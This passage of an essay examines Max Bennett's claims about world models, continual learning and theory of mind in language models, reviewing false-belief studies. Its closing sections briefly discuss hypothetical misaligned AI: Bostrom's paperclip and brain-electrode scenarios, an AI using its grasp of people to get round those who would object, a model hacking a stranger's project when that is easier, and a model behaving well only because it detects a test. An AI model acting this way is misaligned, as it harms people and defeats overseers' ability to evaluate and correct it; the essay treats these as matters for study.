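Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the transformer received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, as if it were a word. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it never learned this well. Its internal representation of a circular orbit was four fuzzy clouds. Without a good map, it could not compute the distances it needed to calculate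 gravity.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network plain numbers, and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then predicted orbits well using Kepler's approach. It calculated the shape of the ellipse from a history of 100 positions and continued the curve.

To get a Newton, they had to cut the history to two positions. Newton's mechanics needs no more than that, because over a short time step Δt the next position is roughly

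x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The last two positions show how fast the planet is moving and in what direction, and the force determines its acceleration. With so little history, the network couldn't fit an ellipse. A probe could recover the force from this network's internal activity almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network with the long history.

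The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's approach. Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. By that standard, Kepler himself had no world model of the solar system. That seems harsh, but Bennett wants a world model to predict the result of a change, and Kepler could not have used his ellipses to predict what would happen if another star passed close by.

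Both experiments used networks that had seen only coordinates. A language model's training text also includes Newton's law and many worked examples, so the model doesn't have to discover the law from orbits. It could still fail to apply the law in a problem that never mentions gravity. Liu's network also had help from the researchers, who knew that two positions would be enough because they already knew the answer.

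Training on sequences seems able to produce real representations of the world, though these may cover only what the training required. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Some language models represent where places are on the globe, for example, but models have also failed to track changing situations and to reason causally over several steps. The failures it cites come from studies published in 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

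### Testing a guess

Bennett distinguishes two kinds of curiosity, and he thinks AI researchers understand only one of them. DeepMind's agents made little progress in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, until the researchers also rewarded them for reaching situations they had failed to predict, and the agents then explored new rooms. Bennett told Lux Capital that this kind of curiosity has nothing to do with testing hypotheses. He is more interested in the discomfort people feel when something does not fit what they already know.

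Bennett said on The Cognitive Revolution that if someone told him one plus one equals four, he would try hard to make sense of the claim, and reject it until he could. A network that receives the same claim as training data simply starts to learn it.

That describes training well, but current models can also test and correct guesses while they work on a task. For example, a model can run a program, read the error message and change the program. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, measures something close to what Bennett asked for. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things and revising guesses that fail. A model that does well at these games must be forming and testing guesses of some kind.

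Mathematics is a better answer to the flat-Earth example, because a model that can prove a statement does not have to rely on how many people believe it. When a model proves a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove, it can't have copied the proof from its training data.

Proofs are unusually convenient to test, though. A model can check each step by reasoning, or have a computer check it, without interacting with the physical world. It can't use either method to find out whether a wet plate will slip from a robot's grip.

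Success in mathematics also doesn't show what text alone can do, because current models learn from images, tool use and reinforcement learning as well as text. In 2024 Bennett described a transformer as a system that learns from a fixed data set, without testing hypotheses or engaging with the world. But a model that learns by running programs has intervened in something and received the result.

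*Why We Need World Models for AGI* treats the action input as the key advantage of world models over language models. But it concedes that a world model trained only on passive observation can learn false causes, and that a system needs enough interventions during training. By that reasoning, a language model that acts can gain some of the same advantage. This weakens Bennett's verdict on language models but fits his theory fairly well, since developers have been adding some of what he said was missing.

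### Keeping what it learned

A language model's weights usually don't change during a task. If a model proved a new theorem, it would have no record of it in a new session unless somebody had trained the model on the result or included the proof in its input.

Developers are wary of letting a model's weights change as it works because of a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on new examples changes the weights w by a rule such as

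w ← w − η∇L(w),

where L is the error on the new examples, ∇L shows how that error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in the rule refers to older tasks. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with the new task can ruin an old one. Bennett ran into this in his own experiments, where models that he trained further on a small data set lost abilities they had had before. People who learn to ride a bicycle do not forget how to drive.

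Developers can mix old examples with the new ones to remedy this, or retrain the model on everything. Bennett told Inner Cosmos that companies were simply spending more money on retraining. He suspects that brains are more selective about when they learn. Some neuroscientists think that certain chemicals allow connections to change only when a prediction has failed. AI agents might also need something like sleep, in which they replay old experiences so they don't forget them. Bennett doesn't expect any of this to replace the usual training method, only to change when and how developers apply it.

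Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used parts of a network so that it can keep learning. But a network that can keep learning may still forget what it learned earlier. Sutton also has a stake in the claim, because he co-founded Oak Lab, a company set up to build agents that learn continuously. In *Intelligence in an Open World*, Mengye Ren of New York University still counts continual learning and memory among the missing pieces.

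Developers can also let a model keep notes and read them at the start of the next session. This doesn't change the weights, so nothing in them is overwritten. Notes may be all that most users need for facts and plans, and an assistant that keeps your address in a file can reasonably be said to have learned it. Notes are less useful for physical skills, since a page of advice on how to hold a wet glass doesn't help a beginner much.

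Bennett's test case is a robot that can do the dishes. He told Lux Capital in 2024 that in five years people might still not have such a robot and might look back on a hype cycle. He also acknowledged that the researchers who expect scale alone to solve robotics might be right.

Success in mathematics is weak evidence of how this will turn out, because by Moravec's paradox we should expect machines to prove theorems before they can clear a table. Even a simple robot arm can move in too many ways to evaluate them all, and Bennett says nobody yet knows how brains narrow the options so quickly. He expects a household robot to need several systems working together, perhaps separate ones for object recognition, language, world modelling and memory of events.

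A robot would face a harder test washing dishes in a stranger's kitchen, where it would have to discover that a drawer sticks, work out how to open it, and remember how the next morning. Washing dishes in one kitchen where engineers have rehearsed every movement would not settle the matter.

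## Whether language models understand what people mean

A robot in a stranger's kitchen would also have to work out what the stranger wants. If she asks it to clear the table, she probably means the plates but not the vase, and wouldn't think to say so. Bennett calls this compression, because the speaker supplies a few words and relies on the listener to infer the rest.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who says "It's a bit hot in here" while you stand next to a closed window. She never mentions the window, but you open it because you can guess what she wants.

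Bayes' rule is one way to write this guess down. If u is what she says and m is something she might mean, then

P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m).

P(u | m) is how likely she would be to choose those words if she meant m, and P(m) is how likely she was to mean m in the first place. People say "It's a bit hot in here" both when they want a window open and when they are just making conversation, so the words are little help in telling which she means. The listener has to rely on P(m), and estimating that takes some knowledge of people.

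### The paperclip factory

To show what happens without that knowledge, Bennett borrows a story from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone asks a superintelligent AI to maximise production at a paperclip factory, and it converts the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. A human manager given the same instruction would assume that the owner wanted to sell the paperclips and keep the staff alive. Bennett said on Inner Cosmos that the manager simulates the owner's mind and infers a complicated set of preferences from a short request.

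In *What Brains of the Past Teach Us*, Bennett concludes that AI cannot be safe without a reliable understanding of how human minds work. People get this understanding from mentalizing, the fourth breakthrough. He thinks the newer parts of the primate neocortex contain a blueprint for giving machines the same ability, but no one understands it yet. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his own account of mentalizing is not nearly detailed enough to build from.

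### Where John looks for the cat

Psychologists often measure this kind of understanding with a false-belief test. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The person taking the test has to say where John will look for the cat when he comes home. To answer "in the basket", they have to remember where John left the cat as well as where it is now. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, children usually develop this ability at about four or five.

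Another version uses a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label, and the question is what she thinks the bag contains.

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave tests like these to early GPT models, which did badly. When he tested newer models, GPT-3.5 answered both the cat and the popcorn questions correctly, and he concluded that the best models performed about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the stories that should have changed the answers.

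| Ullman's change | Why the usual answer is now wrong | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam can see the popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label | She believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | She knows what she put in | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John can see the cat | 94% |
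| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John can see the cat | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John believes him | 97% |
| The question is about Mark | Mark moved the cat himself | 99% |

GPT-3.5 was less certain with other wordings. When the sentence was about which food Sam was delighted to find in the transparent bag, it favoured popcorn. But Ullman argues that failures should count for more than successes in a case like this. Suppose a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications right and then can't work out 213 × 261. We wouldn't give it 99% for multiplication, because it has probably just memorized the easy answers.

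Strachan and his colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 1,907 people and three main models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. They gave each model every test in 15 separate chats and added new questions to the published ones. Both people and models got nearly all the standard false-belief questions right. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony and interpreting hints. The hinting test is the closest of these to the paperclip problem, since the listener has to infer an unstated request.

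GPT-4 did worse than people at recognizing a faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, when Jill has just bought them and put them up. GPT-4 could identify that such a remark would hurt, but when the researchers asked whether the speaker had known the relevant fact, it often answered that the story didn't make this clear. When they asked instead whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not known, GPT-4 got every question right, which means it could work out the answer but had been too cautious to commit to it.

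The researchers also gave the GPT models and 757 people tests altered in ways like Ullman's. The models did badly again, but people also failed half of the altered tests, so the changes are less trivial than Ullman called them in his title. The transparent-box story is ambiguous, because John might still expect to find the cat in the basket as he walks in and notice it in the box a second later. But GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when Ullman had John look carefully around the room, so the ambiguity can't explain everything.

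### What the newer models still got wrong

Later models were much harder to fool. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote fourteen new stories based on Ullman's changes, because newer models might have been trained on his. Anthropic's Claude got full marks on ten of them when it could reason before answering, but on only four when it couldn't. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself.

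Even with reasoning, the models did badly on four of the stories. All of them, including GPT-5, scored zero on the two in which an object lay on top of something instead of inside it. On the two with transparent containers, GPT-5 got partial marks and the others got none. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

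De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the difference is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Claude's remark also fits the simpler explanation that it recognized a famous puzzle and gave the famous answer. But other researchers have found evidence for the first explanation. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps and found that models often failed to infer that a person who sees such a container will recognize what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which spelling out physical implications of this kind removed many of the errors.

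If that is right, the models could reason about what John believes once they knew what he could see. In Bennett's terms, they failed at simulating, the third breakthrough, more than at mentalizing. This gives Bennett some support, but not for the claim the tests were meant to examine. Companies have since released stronger models, which may no longer make these mistakes.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, asked how much of people's performance could come from patterns in language. They gave 192 short passages to 41 models with public weights and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible hiding places. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best model got 74.5% right, while people got about 82.7%.

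These models were small by current standards, and larger ones generally did better, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's best models would do. But no model's word probabilities fully accounted for people's answers, which suggests that people were using something these models had not learned from text.

Trott and colleagues also found that people and models were both more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the sentence described what he "thinks" than when it described where he looks. This bias was about as large in people as in the models. People may therefore pick up some of their habits of inferring what others think from the wording, much as a language model does.

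### Putting yourself in someone else's place

Bennett readily accepts that models are good at these problems. He told Inner Cosmos about a Microsoft study in which researchers reworded some of them so thoroughly that the models were very unlikely to have seen them before. He thinks the models succeed because they learn from a huge number of written examples, whereas people imagine themselves in the other person's situation.

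He also said that any scientist would define theory of mind by this mechanism, not by performance. That goes too far, because De Haan and colleagues quote several definitions from psychology, most of which describe representing mental states and reasoning about them, without requiring anyone to imagine being the other person. Ullman argues more modestly that we can reasonably trust a test when a child passes it and still doubt it when a machine does, because we have reason to think the two work differently.

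Bennett would not trust a robot looking after someone's grandparent to understand how the grandparent felt just because the model inside it was good at word problems. Those problems leave out much of the difficulty because they supply the facts that matter. If an old man skipped lunch because he was embarrassed that he couldn't open a jar, nobody would tell the robot, so it would have to notice the jar and work out why it mattered.

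But a human carer might miss the jar too. Bennett acknowledged on The Cognitive Revolution that people often wrongly assume others feel as they would. A healthy thirty-year-old who asks how she would feel about the jar may conclude that she would just ask for help. A model that had learned from thousands of accounts of old age might make a better guess. Researchers would have to compare robots and human carers in real homes to find out.

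### Minds that are alike

Putting yourself in someone else's place works as well as it does because human brains are so similar. An AI can't rely on this, since it may not react to anything as we would. Bennett doesn't want to give AI the same drives we have, though that could be one way to address the problem. He told Brain Inspired that there is no reason to pass on our "evolutionary baggage", such as competing for rank and wanting to dominate others. So he wants AI to understand feelings it doesn't share, and he says he doesn't know how to make sure it will.

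The dilemma may be less severe than it sounds, because people often understand drives they don't have. A doctor can treat a gambling addict without ever wanting to gamble. Bennett describes how, in the early 2000s, Andrew Ng trained a helicopter to do aerobatic tricks by having the system infer what expert pilots were trying to do. The system didn't need a pilot's pride or fear of crashing. Feelings are harder to infer than a flight path, but GPT-4 identified Lisa's remark as hurtful, and there is no clear reason it would have needed hurt feelings of its own to do so.

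It may be harder to keep our worst drives out of language models, because they learn from what people write, and people write a great deal about rivalry, revenge and getting ahead. A model that learns to predict such writing could also learn to behave that way, even if its developers never wanted it to.

### Knowing what people want and doing it

Bennett treats the paperclip disaster as a misunderstanding, but Bostrom does not think understanding would be enough to prevent such a disaster. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy and that decides to do so by putting electrodes in their brains. He allows that the AI may understand perfectly well that its programmers didn't mean this. The AI would do it anyway, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

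A better understanding of people could make matters worse if an AI has the wrong goal, by helping it predict who would object and how to get round them. Bennett's history of the brain suggests this risk. He thinks mentalizing evolved in a political arms race among primates, and Belle the chimpanzee used hers to keep food from Rock. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) also sees both opportunities and risks in giving language models this ability.

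Suppose researchers ask a model whether hacking into a stranger's software project would be harmful, and it answers yes. This shows that the model can recognize harm, but not that it would avoid hacking in if given a task that was easier to finish that way.

To find out, the researchers would have to give the model such a task and see whether it behaved better when told that the stranger was real. Even then, the result could mislead them. The model might not believe them, or it might behave well only because it had worked out that it was being tested.

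Bennett can reply that understanding people may be necessary for safety but not sufficient. He writes that without it, AI will always risk turning an innocent request into a catastrophe, and that could be true even if some AI understood people perfectly and harmed them anyway. But he puts this under the heading "The secret to AI safety lives in monkey brains", which implies a much stronger claim. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, Emmett Shear of the company Softmax argues that AI needs both a strong theory of mind and a capacity for genuine care. He adds that an AI that just does what its users want would also be dangerous, because some of them will want to do harm.

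Whether an AI needs to understand its owner to be safe depends on what it can do. A machine that can only bend wire into paperclips is safe without knowing anything about its owner's mind. An AI that can hire staff, buy steel and sign contracts needs to know much more about what the owner would object to. It could ask when unsure, which is easier than guessing, but only if it realized there was something to ask about.
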